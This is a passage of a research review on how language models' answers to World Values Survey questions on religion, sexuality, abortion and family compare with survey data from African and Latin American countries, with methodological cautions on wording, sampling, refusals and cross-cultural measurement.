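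The median variation on homosexuality is low partly because several models give the top score every time, so it can hide a model whose answers change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its answer to the first standard prompt in 25 of the 29 other wordings. However, that count includes changes of a single point, and the spread of its answers was only 1.23 points. Variation of that size could change Claude's rank among the models, but it would not lower an answer near the top of the scale to the level of a public that averages 2.

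The small models produce most of the noise, but the three commercial models also exceeded 1 on nine of their thirty questions. GPT-4o accounts for six of those nine, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini for only two. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that GPT-4o may vary its phrasing more, which their software counts as different answers, but they have no direct evidence for this. Claude's figures are minimums because the test did not allow its answers to vary between repeats.

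### Tone, wording and sampling

Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, which Nguyen and Ahmad compare to the distance between countries on their map. Qwen2.5-3B moved the least, by at most 0.11 units. Both the friendly and the combative tone moved the models, on average, toward secular and self-expressive values, and the combative tone raised them by an average of 0.51 units on the vertical axis.

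Tone may not be the whole explanation, because many of the friendly and combative prompts also ask for an "honest", "genuine" or "true" answer. That wording could lead a model to give its own view instead of an average person's. Whatever the cause, a researcher who asks for honest opinions will probably find a larger gap between models and African publics than one who uses the plain prompt.

Small changes in wording also affect the results. In an earlier run, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had refused to answer the usual wording. The median ratio for that question was 1.45, the worst of the ten. When they went back to asking how important God is, the ratio fell to 0.95. They advise keeping the survey's wording even if it leads to more refusals.

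The way the researcher collects the answer can matter even more. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small open models. Some prompts asked only for a number and others asked for reasoning first. He also compared each model's single likeliest answer with a set of answers drawn at random in proportion to their probability. For one Mistral model that reasoned first, the two ways of collecting answers gave very different results:

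- With random draws, its mean squared difference from Americans was 0.022, on answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. That is a typical gap of 1.3 points on a ten-point question.
- With the likeliest answer only, the difference was 0.188, or about 3.9 points.

Germans and Iranians differ by 0.069, or about 2.4 points. The same model therefore looks either fairly close to Americans or further from them than Germans are from Iranians. Tao and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which in effect takes the model's most likely answer. In Libovický's tests, taking the most likely answer made models look further from the public, so the standard procedure may overstate some gaps. He recommends dozens of randomly sampled answers per question.

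He also found that a model can match a public's average answers and still get the connections between answers wrong. In real populations some opinions go together, as when religious people are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The Mistral run that best matched American averages had a pattern of correlations that differed more from the American pattern than the patterns of any two countries in his study differed from each other.

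### When the model won't answer

Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave no usable answer on homosexuality or abortion under any of the thirty wordings, so it has no position on Nguyen and Ahmad's map, which requires all ten answers. AceGPT has no position either, because it never answered the question on national pride in that test.

These gaps are in the questions that a study of traditional values most needs. The survey data also have gaps there, because Daryani and colleagues had to drop the questions on God, abortion and homosexuality for Egypt. A comparison of Llama with Egypt would therefore be missing both model and survey data on much of the subject.

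Filling the gaps with a neutral number is usually a bad idea. Nguyen and Ahmad did this for AceGPT as an illustration, using what they describe as the midpoint of the national pride scale. The model landed nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern country nearby. The midpoint of that scale is 2.5, while the average respondent in Daryani and colleagues' data answers 1.55, between "very" and "quite" proud, so the filler itself would have pushed the model toward the secular end.

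Partial refusals are easier to miss. Mistral-7B gave usable answers for only 18 of the 30 wordings of the question on God, and those answers had a spread of 3.74 points. On a ten-point scale, a spread that large means some answers were at least seven points apart. Their average would look like a moderate view that the model may never have given. AceGPT gave only nine usable answers on abortion, and its ratio of 5.56 was the highest in the study.

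Refusals also depend on the sampling settings. When Nguyen and Ahmad repeated one prompt ten times with more randomness, Llama answered on homosexuality three times but never on abortion. A researcher who gets a refusal should try again before recording that the model has no answer.

### What holds up

Under the standard tone, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were in the self-expressive half of the map, with horizontal positions from 0.88 to 6.05. Four of the ten were in the traditional half, and vertical positions ranged from −1.72 to 3.96. The lean toward self-expression therefore holds across developers, but the map gives much weaker support to the claim that models are secular.

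This helps more with Africa than with Latin America. Nigeria, Ghana, Zimbabwe and Ethiopia are in the left (survival) half, so it is fairly safe to say that models are to the right of them. Latin American countries range from about the middle to somewhat right of it, so a model in the right half could be close to several of them.

Steady answers are not necessarily good. Qwen2.5-3B had no ratio above 1 and hardly reacted to tone, but its vertical position of 3.96 was too high to fit on the plotted map. Nguyen and Ahmad say that their ratio tests whether a measurement is consistent, and that a consistent measurement may still have nothing to do with culture.

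They also argue that the Western lean comes less from the training text than from how researchers have given the survey to models. Their evidence is that the Chinese-developed Qwen models also landed on the self-expressive side and that the Arabic model did not move toward Arab countries. This doesn't rule out the training text as a cause, because the Qwen models also learned from a great deal of English.

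Every prompt in the study was in English, which Nguyen and Ahmad list as a limitation, so their ratios may not apply to prompts in Spanish or Hausa. They also note that reducing ten answers to two coordinates discards much of the information in them, and that the survey data may be out of date. Because all thirty prompts described a generic human being, the study can't show how consistently a model answers as a Ghanaian.

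### Free text and scenarios

People rarely ask a chatbot for a number from 1 to 10, so a model's survey answers may be a poor guide to what it writes in ordinary use. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, put the ten map questions to five models in four formats: the usual scale, the same scale reversed, a statement on which the model had to take a clear stance, and a statement it could discuss freely. GPT-4o then converted the written answers into survey codes. The models answered as a married, 52-year-old, upper-middle-class man from Berlin, Dhaka or New York, so the study did not test their default answers. It also included no African or Latin American country.

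Reversing the scale changed the results, though it should not have. In one example, GPT-4o, answering as the man from Berlin, rated the importance of God at 6. On the reversed scale it answered 8, which is equivalent to 3 on the original scale. When GPT-4o answered as the man from Dhaka, its agreement with the survey fell from 85% to 62%, on a score that gives partial credit for close answers.

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models come closer to a culture's views when they can write freely, but their figures are mixed. With English prompts, Llama 3.3's agreement with Germany rose from 57% on the usual scale to 75% in free text, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 89% to 75%. The statements that models respond to in free text also differ from the questions they replace. A person who would rate abortion at 7 on the scale will probably disagree that it is *always* justifiable, so the free-text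 format can make a fairly liberal answer look traditional.

About 5% to 7% of the written answers for Germany and the United States took no codable position, mostly on God and abortion. This never happened for Bangladesh or for the Philippines, which Kabir and colleagues added later. They interpret the evasive answers as accurately reflecting individualistic societies. Alternatively, the model may slip back into an assistant's cautious manner because a German or American persona is close to how it already writes. If so, evasive answers would be rarer for a Nigerian persona than in the default answers real users get.

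*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, by Dang, Kieu and Masud, replaces the questions with dilemmas. In one, a company plans to replace religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose this. The three small open models came out more secular and self-expressive in the dilemmas than when they answered direct questions. When no country was named, their scenario positions were 1.71 to 2.14 units from Denmark and 2.65 to 3.90 from Mexico. This suggests that the Western lean is not just a product of the rating scale. Direct questions may understate it, since 40% of the answers Alibaba's Qwen gave to them were a noncommittal 5 or 6.

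There are two reasons for caution. First, as the previous section showed, the conversion from probabilities to survey scores makes an undecided model look secular. Second, the study's profile of a typical Mexican describes him as "Not at all happy", although Mexicans are among the happiest people in the survey. This looks like a reversed scale, and if the same mistake affected Mexico's coordinates, the distance to Mexico is also wrong.

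A scenario also has to measure the same thing as the question it replaces. Dang and colleagues checked this with 65 Vietnamese respondents who answered both. Direct answers correlated well with scenario choices on God (0.65), respect for authority (0.58) and homosexuality (0.57). The correlation was only 0.12 for national pride and 0.07 for abortion, although a second statistical test did find a link for abortion. Scenarios therefore look usable for the first three topics, at least in Vietnam.

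People's answers also change with the question format. In *LKValues* (2026), a study of Sri Lankan values, many respondents rated "political freedom" as not very important but supported it when a question described a concrete situation. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only a weak link between stated values and scenario choices in both people and models. A difference between a model's scenario choices and Ghanaians' survey answers could therefore come from the format rather than from values. A fair test would give Ghanaians the same scenarios as the model.

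### Do the survey questions mean the same everywhere?

Suppose a model rates abortion at 8 and a country averages 2. Part of that gap could come from how people in the country understand the question or use the scale. Survey researchers check for such problems by testing for *measurement invariance*, or whether answers to a set of questions are related in the same way in every country. If Danes who accept abortion also tend to value independence in children, but the two attitudes are unrelated in Ghana, a score that adds them up may not measure the same thing in both countries.

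Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, found little evidence that either of the map's axes reflects a consistent set of attitudes. The scores seemed comparable only among a small number of rich democracies, which would undermine most comparisons involving Africa or Latin America. However, Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, points out that their test covered only four of ten cultural zones, three of them represented by a single country each.

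Welzel and Inglehart, who created the map, replied in the same journal with *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). They argue that their scores describe societies, not personalities, so the answers need not correlate at the individual level. They judge a country's score by whether it is linked to other facts about the country. According to Sokolov, they report that their value measures explain 60% to 80% of the variation in dozens of indicators of development, history and institutions across some 100 countries.

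Sokolov answers that averaging removes individual mistakes but not errors that a whole country shares, such as a bad translation or a habit of choosing extreme answers. He imagines two countries with the same opinion on a four-point question. If people in one prefer the end of the scale and people in the other avoid it, their averages could be close to 4 and 3, a gap of a third of the scale's range even though they hold the same opinion.

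Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*, later traced much of the tests' failure to arithmetic. If nearly everyone in a country answers 1 on homosexuality, the answers vary too little to correlate with anything else, so the test fails even if everyone understood the question. Zhirkov and Welzel (2024), in *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research*, found this pattern in questions about sexual freedom. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that statistical methods exist for such lopsided answers. They add that links between the scores and other facts can't prove that the scores are comparable, because interpreting those links already assumes that they are.

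The dispute is still open, but it is mainly about scores that combine several questions, which is another reason to compare answers one at a time. Using a test that tolerates small differences, Sokolov found that the questions on homosexuality, abortion and divorce were approximately comparable across all the countries in the survey. Abortion is therefore among the safer questions for comparing people across countries, although the models' answers to it are among the noisiest. Happiness looks less safe, because its meaning varies by culture. *Advancing Comparative Research*, an editorial on survey methods, notes that people in some cultures understand it as a personal achievement and in others as closeness to other people. This is a problem for comparisons with Latin America, where high reported happiness moves Mexico a long way to the right on the map.

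The question is less likely to account for a large gap than a small one. A shared error as large as the one in Sokolov's deliberately extreme example would shift the average by three points on a ten-point question. That could explain a one-point gap, but not all of a six-point gap on abortion. The risk is also smaller when a study compares two models with the same country, since any error in the country's average affects both gaps equally. If the model's task is to predict what Nigerians told interviewers, the respondents' habits in using the scale are part of the correct answer.

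Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives some support for using simple country averages. In surveys of trust from 39 countries, these averages were almost identical to scores that corrected for differences in measurement. But the data came from the European Social Survey, so the result may not hold in Ghana or Guatemala, and Bratt warns that simple averages can make results look more precise than they are.

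### What a report should state

- The model's exact version, the date of the test and the temperature.
- The full prompt, including its language, and whether it asked for a default answer, a persona's answer or a population estimate.
- How many wordings and repeats the researcher used, with at least one different tone and, for rating questions, a reversed scale.
- The average and spread of the model's answers to each question, next to the country's average and the year of its survey.
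- The number of refusals and unreadable answers to each question, and how the researcher handled them.
- For free text or scenarios, how the researcher converted the answers into survey scores, and whether people in the country have answered in the same format.
- For any map distance, which questions produce most of it.

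## Measuring the gap on religion

In the World Values Survey's 2018 interviews, 86% of Nigerians chose 10 when asked to rate the importance of God in their lives from 1 to 10. In Uruguay in 2022, 40% chose 10 and 19% chose 1. The response counts in the IHSN Survey Catalog give averages of 9.46 for Nigeria and 6.56 for Uruguay, before any weighting to match each country's population. A model would have to answer very differently for the two countries to be right about both.

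### What people say about God and religion

Surveys have asked about the importance of God and the importance of religion as separate questions, in different countries and years. For Chile, IHSN's *World Values Survey 2012, Wave 6* (2021) gives an average of 8.23 for the importance of God. Religion Unplugged's *Examining The Countries That Are The Most (And Least) Religious* (2023) reports Wave 7 answers on the importance of religion in Mexico and Uruguay. King's College London's *Lost faith* reports the share of people who believe in God.

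The other figures in the table come from Pew surveys. Comboni Missionaries' *How people around the world view religion's role in their countries* (2019) reprints results for Nigeria and Kenya. Trust Magazine's *Religion's Importance Varies Around the World* covers several other African countries, and Pew Research Center gives separate figures for Christians in Brazil and Chile.

| Country | Importance of God, average | Importance of religion | Believe in God |
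|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 9.46 (2018) | 96% "very important" (reported 2019) | 99% (2018) |
| Kenya | – | 93% "very important" (reported 2019) | – |
| Senegal, Tanzania, Zambia | – | At least 90% "very important" (between 2008 and 2023) | – |
| Brazil | – | 87% of Christians "very important" | 96% (2018) |
| Mexico | – | About half "very important" (2018) | 96% (2018) |
| Chile | 8.23 (2012) | 56% of Christians "very important" | – |
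| Uruguay | 6.56 (2022) | About a third "not very" and a third "not at all" important (2022) | – |

Results depend heavily on which question is asked. Nigeria and Mexico are three points apart on belief in God but more than forty apart on whether religion is very important. A model that correctly predicts nearly universal belief in both countries could still be far off in estimating how much religion matters to Mexicans.

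Uruguay is often described as secular, and two-thirds of its people say religion isn't important to them. Yet just over half rated the importance of God at 8 or higher. The two groups add up to nearly 120%, so at least almost a fifth of Uruguayans must belong to both. Testing a model only on "religion" would miss these people. Chile's average on the God question in 2012 was above the pooled survey mean of 7.67, although Religion Unplugged counts Chile with Argentina and Uruguay among the region's less religious countries.

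Attendance also varies among Latin American countries. In Pew's 2013–14 survey, 13% of Uruguayans and 45% of Brazilians said they went to services every week. In most of the sub-Saharan countries Pew surveyed in 2008–09, a clear majority said the same. The ten map questions don't include attendance, so studies built on the map have no model answers to compare with these figures.

Religious faith counts toward the map as one of the qualities for children. GESIS publishes weighted tables of the joint survey's answers by country, where researchers can look up Nigeria, Guatemala or Chile.

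Ghana has no Wave 7 interviews, but Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (2025) covers it. Pew interviewed people face to face in early 2024 in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru. A comparison could use the report's questions on spirits and the afterlife for all nine countries without relying on data from 2017 or 2018.

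### Default answers

The survey asks how important God is "in your life", but a model has no life in that sense. An answer of 1 may only mean that the model doesn't worship anyone. Tao and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for an average human being's answer, but a low number could then be a poor estimate of other people's faith.

The models' positions on the map don't establish how they answered the question about God. GPT-4o's position beside Finland is consistent with a low answer, but eight different answers could produce the same height on the map.

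A question about belief in general would suit a model better. Pew Research Center (2020) asked people to choose between the statement that belief in God is necessary to be moral and have good values and the statement that it isn't. A model can choose one without claiming to pray. The survey also covered South Africa, which is missing from Wave 7.

The Nigerian average is so high that the direction of the gap is hardly in doubt, whatever the wording. A model whose default answer on the importance of God is 8 or lower falls at least 1.46 points below that average, but an answer of 8 would be 1.44 points above Uruguay's. Whether a model is less religious than Latin Americans therefore depends on which country it is compared with.

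### Population estimates and the item table

Daryani and colleagues asked four 2026 models to estimate how a population would answer, and published the models' average for each question beside the survey average. The table shows the two religious items and two of the other qualities for children. The last column gives the difference divided by the standard deviation among survey respondents.

| Item | Models' average | Pooled survey average | Difference in standard deviations |
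|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God, 1–10 | 7.25 | 7.67 | −0.14 |
| Religious faith, share naming it | 31% | 41% | −0.20 |
| Independence, share naming it | 35% | 50% | −0.30 |
| Determination, share naming it | 32% | 37% | −0.09 |

At first sight, the models slightly underestimate how religious people are. On the question about God, they are too low by less than half a point, which is much smaller than the difference between any two of the country averages above.

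The ten-point shortfall on religious faith is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models' shares are too low for all four qualities that count toward the map, including independence, which is on the secular side, and obedience. Faith makes up 24.2% of the four shares combined in the models' estimates and 24.8% in the survey, so its weight relative to the other three is almost right. The models may have underestimated how many qualities people pick in total, or overestimated how often people pick unscored ones such as hard work and tolerance. Either mistake would lower the figure for faith even if the models made no error specific to religion.

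These errors can also cancel out on the map. Each item makes up an eighth of the traditional–secular score, so the two religious items together raise the average by about 0.04 units, and the low figure for independence lowers it by about the same amount. This helps explain how Claude, Gemini and GPT could place countries slightly too far toward tradition overall even though the table shows that they somewhat understate religion.

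The bigger problem is that the two columns don't cover matching groups of people. The survey average pools individual respondents, so a country with more interviews counts for more. The models' average comes from their answers about populations, and it's unclear from the table whether it includes answers to the prompt that named no country. It may also include estimates for China, Egypt and Iraq, where the survey lacks enough answers about God in at least one wave. Some of the 0.42-point difference could come from the mix of countries.

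African answers hardly affect these averages. Nigeria and Zimbabwe, the only sub-Saharan countries in the data, supplied about 4% of the interviews. If the models rated both countries two points too low on God and got every other country right, their overall average would fall by only about 0.1. Errors in Europe and Asia could make the average 0.42 too low even if the estimates for Nigeria were right. The table therefore gives no direct evidence that models underestimate religion in Africa or Latin America.

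The data needed for a proper comparison should be in "cultural-trajectories", the public GitHub repository that Daryani and colleagues name for the outputs of all four models. With the models' estimates for the God item, a researcher could subtract the survey's 9.46 from those for Nigeria and 6.56 from those for Uruguay. The published country distances can't replace this step because they combine the God item with up to twelve others.

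### The gap for Nigeria and Uruguay

Until someone makes that comparison, the overall averages can at least show how far each country is from the models' general picture of people.

| | Nigeria, 2018 | Uruguay, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Country's average on God | 9.46 | 6.56 |
| Models' overall average minus country's | −2.21 | +0.69 |
| Pooled survey average minus country's | −1.79 | +1.11 |

Because 7.25 is an average over many populations, −2.21 and +0.69 are not errors in a model's estimates for the two countries. Most of the Nigerian gap is there because Nigerians are more religious than most people surveyed. The models' lower average adds the remaining 0.42. In Uruguay, that lower average brings the models closer to the public. A model with the same slight secular bias everywhere would therefore look worse in Nigeria and better in Uruguay.

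Averages are also a poor way to judge a single default or persona answer in a divided country. If a model answering as a typical Uruguayan chooses 7, it is within half a point of the national average, but fewer than 5% of Uruguayans chose 7, and their answers are on average 3.2 points away from it. In Nigeria, an answer of 10 is 0.54 points from the average, yet 86% of respondents chose it. A better test for Uruguay is whether a model predicts two large groups at opposite ends of the scale.

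### What other studies add for these regions

Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoCulture*, tested six models' population estimates on survey questions that people in a country had answered in at least two different years. They counted an estimate as accurate if its normalised distance from the survey's spread of answers was at most 0.10. This distance is how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one spread into the other, as a share of the scale's length, so 0.10 is 0.9 points on a ten-point question.

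On questions where opinion had hardly changed, the models got both years right 71% to 73% of the time in sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa, and the West. This is evidence against the idea that models are much less accurate about African opinion in general. But these questions cover trust, work, democracy and many other subjects as well as religion, and for each model the researchers had already removed the quarter of questions on which its undated estimates were furthest from the survey results.

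The test is also fairly easy to pass when almost everyone agrees. A model that predicted a 10 for every Nigerian on the importance of God would have a distance of 0.06 and count as accurate, even though 14% of Nigerians gave a different answer. The same approach fails for Uruguay, where predicting a 7 for everyone gives a distance of 0.35. A model may therefore score well on religion in very devout countries by doing little more than repeating the stereotype.

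An older study, *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism* (Benkler, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, 2023), found errors in the opposite direction from those in the item table. Overall, the models' writing leaned more traditional than people's survey answers. The researchers had models write free text as people from different countries, including Nigeria and Venezuela, and used a language-processing program to judge which World Values Survey statements the text agreed or conflicted with.

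The errors were smallest for Nigeria and Venezuela. This might reflect good knowledge of these countries, but a model that exaggerates faith everywhere will also be most accurate where faith is strongest, because it has little room to exaggerate there. The models are now three years old, and answers given under personas don't show how the models answer by default. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that errors about religious countries always make them look too secular.

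For these two regions, the evidence supports a gap between the most religious publics and any moderate default answer, but not yet the claim that models asked about Nigeria or Brazil underestimate how religious those countries are.

### How seldom models bring up religion

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models mention religion when answering ordinary personal questions, rather than survey questions about God. The researchers asked 27 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 150 questions about matters such as grief, forgiveness, infidelity and the purpose of life. None of the questions mentioned religion. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked each answer for any reference to a religion, a religious leader or a practice such as prayer or meditation.

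On average, the models mentioned religion in about 8% of their answers. The researchers asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect religion in an answer to such questions, and the average reply was around "maybe". Across questions, people's expectations correlated only weakly with what the models did (0.26).

The 8% comes from questions that a filter picked from real chats because religion seemed especially relevant to them. From 343 of these, Wingate and colleagues kept the 150 with the largest mismatch between people's expectations and the models' answers. This selection makes the benchmark useful for comparing models and for seeing whether a new one does better. But it also exaggerates the gap, so the 8% does not estimate how often models mention religion in advice generally.

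The scoring may be too strict as well. One answer the researchers give as an example of a complete omission recommends talking to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor", and a spiritual adviser could reasonably count as a religious leader. The rubric may also be too lenient in accepting meditation, which many people practise without any religion.

The study is also unclear about which subjects have the largest gap. Its results section lists grief and happiness among the subjects where models mention religion more often, but its discussion lists both among those where models mention it least. The overall finding doesn't depend on which section is right, but the claim that models mention religion on abstract questions and leave it out of personal ones does.

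None of the raters were African or Latin American. Americans who were more religious expected more religion in the answers, and in Pew's figures 92% of Kenyan Christians call religion very important, compared with 55% of American Christians. This suggests, though only by inference, that a Kenyan panel would probably find the omission larger. However, the raters were judging a conversation "between two ordinary people", not advice from a chatbot, and some devout people may prefer to hear about God from a pastor.

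A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers would collect advice questions from users in Nairobi or Guatemala City, ask people there what a good answer should contain, and give the questions to models in the language the users wrote in. They should keep all the questions, including those on which models and people already agree.

### Possible causes

The usual explanation is that models learn from the internet, where people write less about faith than the public as a whole would report in a survey. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (Iacus, Porro and Qi, 2026) provides a partial test, although it doesn't study models' values. It compares geotagged tweets that language models had sorted by topic with World Values Survey answers from 30 countries. The tweets were used to measure belief in God, belief in an afterlife and religious comfort, and the survey answers covered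 the importance of God, belief in an afterlife and religious identity.

Countries with more religious tweets also tended to be more religious in the survey, with a correlation of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.77). Online text helps predict which countries are devout, but it accounts for only about a third of the variation between them. A model that learned about countries from such text alone would often misjudge which of two countries is more religious.

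The study can't show whether online writing makes every country look less religious, because Iacus and colleagues standardised both sets of figures before comparing them. People who share their location on Twitter are also an unusual group, and tweets are only one kind of text that developers might use. In Pew's data, more educated adults in Brazil, Nigeria and Argentina were 12 to 15 percentage points less likely to say that religion had become more important in their country. If educated people write more of what is online, their view of religion will be overrepresented. This is only a small clue, because the question was about religion's place in society and the answers may not reflect people's own faith.

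Training text is a less convincing explanation for why models leave religion out of their advice. The same sort of model that estimates the world's average answer about God to within half a point hardly mentions prayer to someone who is grieving. It evidently has the information, but something else affects whether it uses it.

The later stages of training, when developers teach a model how to behave as an assistant, are an obvious possible cause of the omission. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in the behaviour guidelines that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models, so the omission probably doesn't come from an explicit rule in those documents. The researchers suggest instead that training incentives and safety policies favour secular, therapeutic advice. Raters could produce the same result by marking down answers that assume a user's faith.

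xAI's Grok 4.20 treated religion differently from the other models. Wingate and colleagues wonder whether this is because it was trained on posts from X, where people often argue about religion, or because it is less cautious about the subject. They can't tell which from their data. The cleanest test would be to ask one model the same advice questions before and after its assistant training. If religion disappears from the answers only after that stage, the earlier training text isn't the main cause.

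A third possible cause is uncertainty, which can lower a model's estimates even if it has no secular leaning. A model that is uncertain how a country would answer may spread some of its estimate evenly over the scale. If it started with the correct distribution of answers and replaced a quarter of it with an even spread, its estimated average would fall only from 6.56 to 6.29 for Uruguay, but from 9.46 to 8.47 for Nigeria. Nigeria's actual average is so near the top of the scale that almost any uncertainty lowers the estimate.

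A language model that leans secular would make Nigeria look less religious than it is, and so would one that hedges by answering near the middle of the scale. The two effects should differ in a country where few people consider God important, such as Sweden. A secular lean would still lower the estimate there, while hedging would raise it. A study of how models underestimate religiosity in Africa should therefore include at least one very secular country to distinguish the two.

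## Measuring the gap on family, sexuality and abortion

Argentines, Brazilians and Mexicans are less likely than Americans to call homosexuality morally unacceptable but more likely to say this about abortion. Large majorities in Kenya and Nigeria object to both. A comparison that treats family and sexuality as a single subject will therefore misrepresent Latin American opinion, because many people there hold a mix of views that can't be predicted by calling them "traditional".

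### Homosexuality, abortion and divorce

Pew Research Center's *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026) has the most recent figures. In early 2025, people in 25 countries said whether each of nine behaviours was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The table gives the percentage who chose "unacceptable".

| Country | Homosexuality | Abortion | Divorce |
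|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 19 | 53 | 12 |
| Mexico | 24 | 60 | 24 |
| Brazil | 28 | 73 | 21 |
| South Africa | 49 | 65 | 38 |
| Kenya | 80 | 81 | 30 |
| Nigeria | 96 | 86 | 55 |
| United States | 39 | 47 | 23 |
| Sweden | 5 | 5 | 4 |

In Brazil, the share of people who object to abortion is 45 points higher than the share who object to homosexuality. The difference is 36 points in Mexico, 34 in Argentina, 16 in South Africa and one in Kenya. In Nigeria, more people object to homosexuality than to abortion.

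Nigeria is the only one of the six African and Latin American countries where a majority objects to divorce. Kenyans are twice as likely as Americans to object to homosexuality but only seven percentage points more likely to object to divorce. A model that described Kenyans as strict on all family matters would overstate their opposition to divorce.

It would have been closer in 2013, when 59% of Kenyans objected to divorce. That share has since halved, the largest change on divorce in any country Pew surveyed in both years. In South Africa, the share calling homosexuality unacceptable fell from 62% to 49% over the same period, according to MambaOnline's *Almost Half of South Africans Believe Homosexuality Is Morally Wrong*.

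Religion and sex don't predict these views the same way everywhere. In Brazil and South Africa, most people with no religious affiliation say abortion is wrong, compared with about one in ten or fewer in Europe. In Kenya, more women than men object to abortion. These are good cases for testing a persona prompt, because a model that gives a non-religious Brazilian or a Kenyan woman the views of a European counterpart will probably be wrong.

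### The split inside Latin America

*Justifiability of homosexuality*, a page on the LGBT rights tracker Equaldex, groups the 2017–2022 answers to the ten-point WVS question into 1–3 and 8–10. Guatemala's figures below come from the response counts in the IHSN Survey Catalog. The remaining respondents chose 4 to 7 or didn't answer.

| Country | Chose 1–3 | Chose 8–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uruguay | 24% | 49% |
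| Brazil | 33% | 25% |
| Chile | 29% | 20% |
| Mexico | 43% | 19% |
| Guatemala | 54% | 15% |
| Ecuador | 53% | 14% |
| Bolivia | 55% | 10% |
| Peru | 65% | 7% |
| Kenya | 65% | 10% |
| Nigeria | 94% | 2% |

A slightly larger share of Uruguayans than of the French (47%) chose 8 to 10, but Peruvians answered much like Kenyans. Region is therefore a poor guide to what a model should predict for a given Latin American country. Kenya and Nigeria also differ by almost thirty points on outright rejection.

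Barrientos and Bahamondes (2022) used the same survey to compare eleven Latin American countries, with interviews from before Uruguay's. Argentina and Puerto Rico were the most accepting, followed by Chile and Brazil, with averages close to 5. Guatemala, Nicaragua, Bolivia and Peru were the least accepting. Barrientos and Bahamondes liken these four to Ethiopia, Lebanon and China. That seems too strong, at least for Lebanon and China, where about 80% of people chose 1 to 3, compared with 54% to 65% in Guatemala, Bolivia and Peru.

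They also found that answers within Argentina, Brazil and Puerto Rico cluster at the bottom, middle and top of the scale. Many Brazilians hold firm views in opposite directions, so an average near 5 doesn't mean that most are lukewarm. As with religion in Uruguay, a model should be able to predict the separate groups.

The choice of survey also affects the size of the gap. In the WVS, 43% of Mexicans chose 1 to 3 in 2018, but only 24% told Pew in 2025 that homosexuality was unacceptable. In Kenya, Pew's figure is higher, at 80% compared with 65% in the WVS in 2021. Some of these differences could reflect real change. But Pew also offers "not a moral issue" as an answer, which the WVS does not, and someone who chooses it might well have given a low number on the WVS scale.

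### Gender roles in the family

The evidence on gender roles is thinner. GESIS's joint European and World Values Survey file includes questions about men's and women's roles at work and in the family, whether people have a duty to society to have children, and whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. A researcher could compare a model's answers to all of these with those from Nigeria or Guatemala. *Family policy from a global perspective*, which uses World Values Survey data, finds that Asian and African societies tend to be the most restrictive on family questions. It names India, not an African country, as particularly conservative on homosexuality, abortion and divorce.

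*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) gives examples of statements about men and women on which countries differ, and lists some models that agreed with the statements.

| Statement | Country agreeing most | Country agreeing least | Models that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man should know where his wife or girlfriend is all the time | Kenya | New Zealand | GPT-3.5, BLOOM |
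| A man who cannot father children is not a real man | Zimbabwe | Japan | Llama-3, BLOOM |
| Men, not women, should provide for the family | Zimbabwe | Australia | GPT-3.5, Qwen |
| It is a woman's responsibility to avoid getting pregnant | Zimbabwe | Australia | GPT-3.5 |

The ranking doesn't show how many Zimbabweans agree, so it gives the direction of the gap but not its size. The models are also old. Still, GPT-3.5 agreed with three of the four statements even though its answers across the whole survey were closer to Western publics than those of any other model in the study, so a model can lean Western overall and give a very traditional answer about husbands and wives.

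### Default answers

On homosexuality, some models have a default answer that hardly any African respondent would give. Nguyen and Ahmad found that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Phi3-Mini gave it the most accepting score, 10, every time. That is higher than the average in Sweden, let alone Nigeria. Sweden's average can't be above about 9.1, because 8% of Swedes chose 1 to 3 and another 12% chose 4 to 7 or didn't answer.

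The prompts told the models to answer as an average human being, who would give a rating of about 4. An answer of 10 overestimates that by more than six points. It is more likely the answer that training has taught these models to give on the subject, whoever the prompt describes.

This finding may not hold for all models, because these four are old or small. In the same test, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave answers that varied with the wording, and Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer.

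The models show no similar agreement on abortion. Nguyen and Ahmad report that it is one of the two questions on which the models' usual answers differ most, and the one with the noisiest answers. A claim about a default answer on abortion therefore needs to name the model, and preferably the question's wording too.

Three of the four models that always gave homosexuality a 10 are in the traditional half of the cultural map. On its vertical traditional–secular axis, Phi3-Mini scores −1.16, Mistral-7B −1.51 and GPT-4o-mini −1.72. The fourth model, GPT-4o, is just on the secular side at 0.18. The axis doesn't include homosexuality, so a study that reported only this axis would describe three of the four models as traditional.

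### The gap for Nigeria and Guatemala

Guatemala is a useful Latin American test because it is less accepting than its better-studied neighbours. Of the 1,205 people there who answered the homosexuality question in 2019–20, 500 chose 1 and 84 chose 10. Their scores total 4,495, an average of 3.73. For Nigeria, IHSN gives an average of 2.01 in 2012. Neither average uses survey weights.

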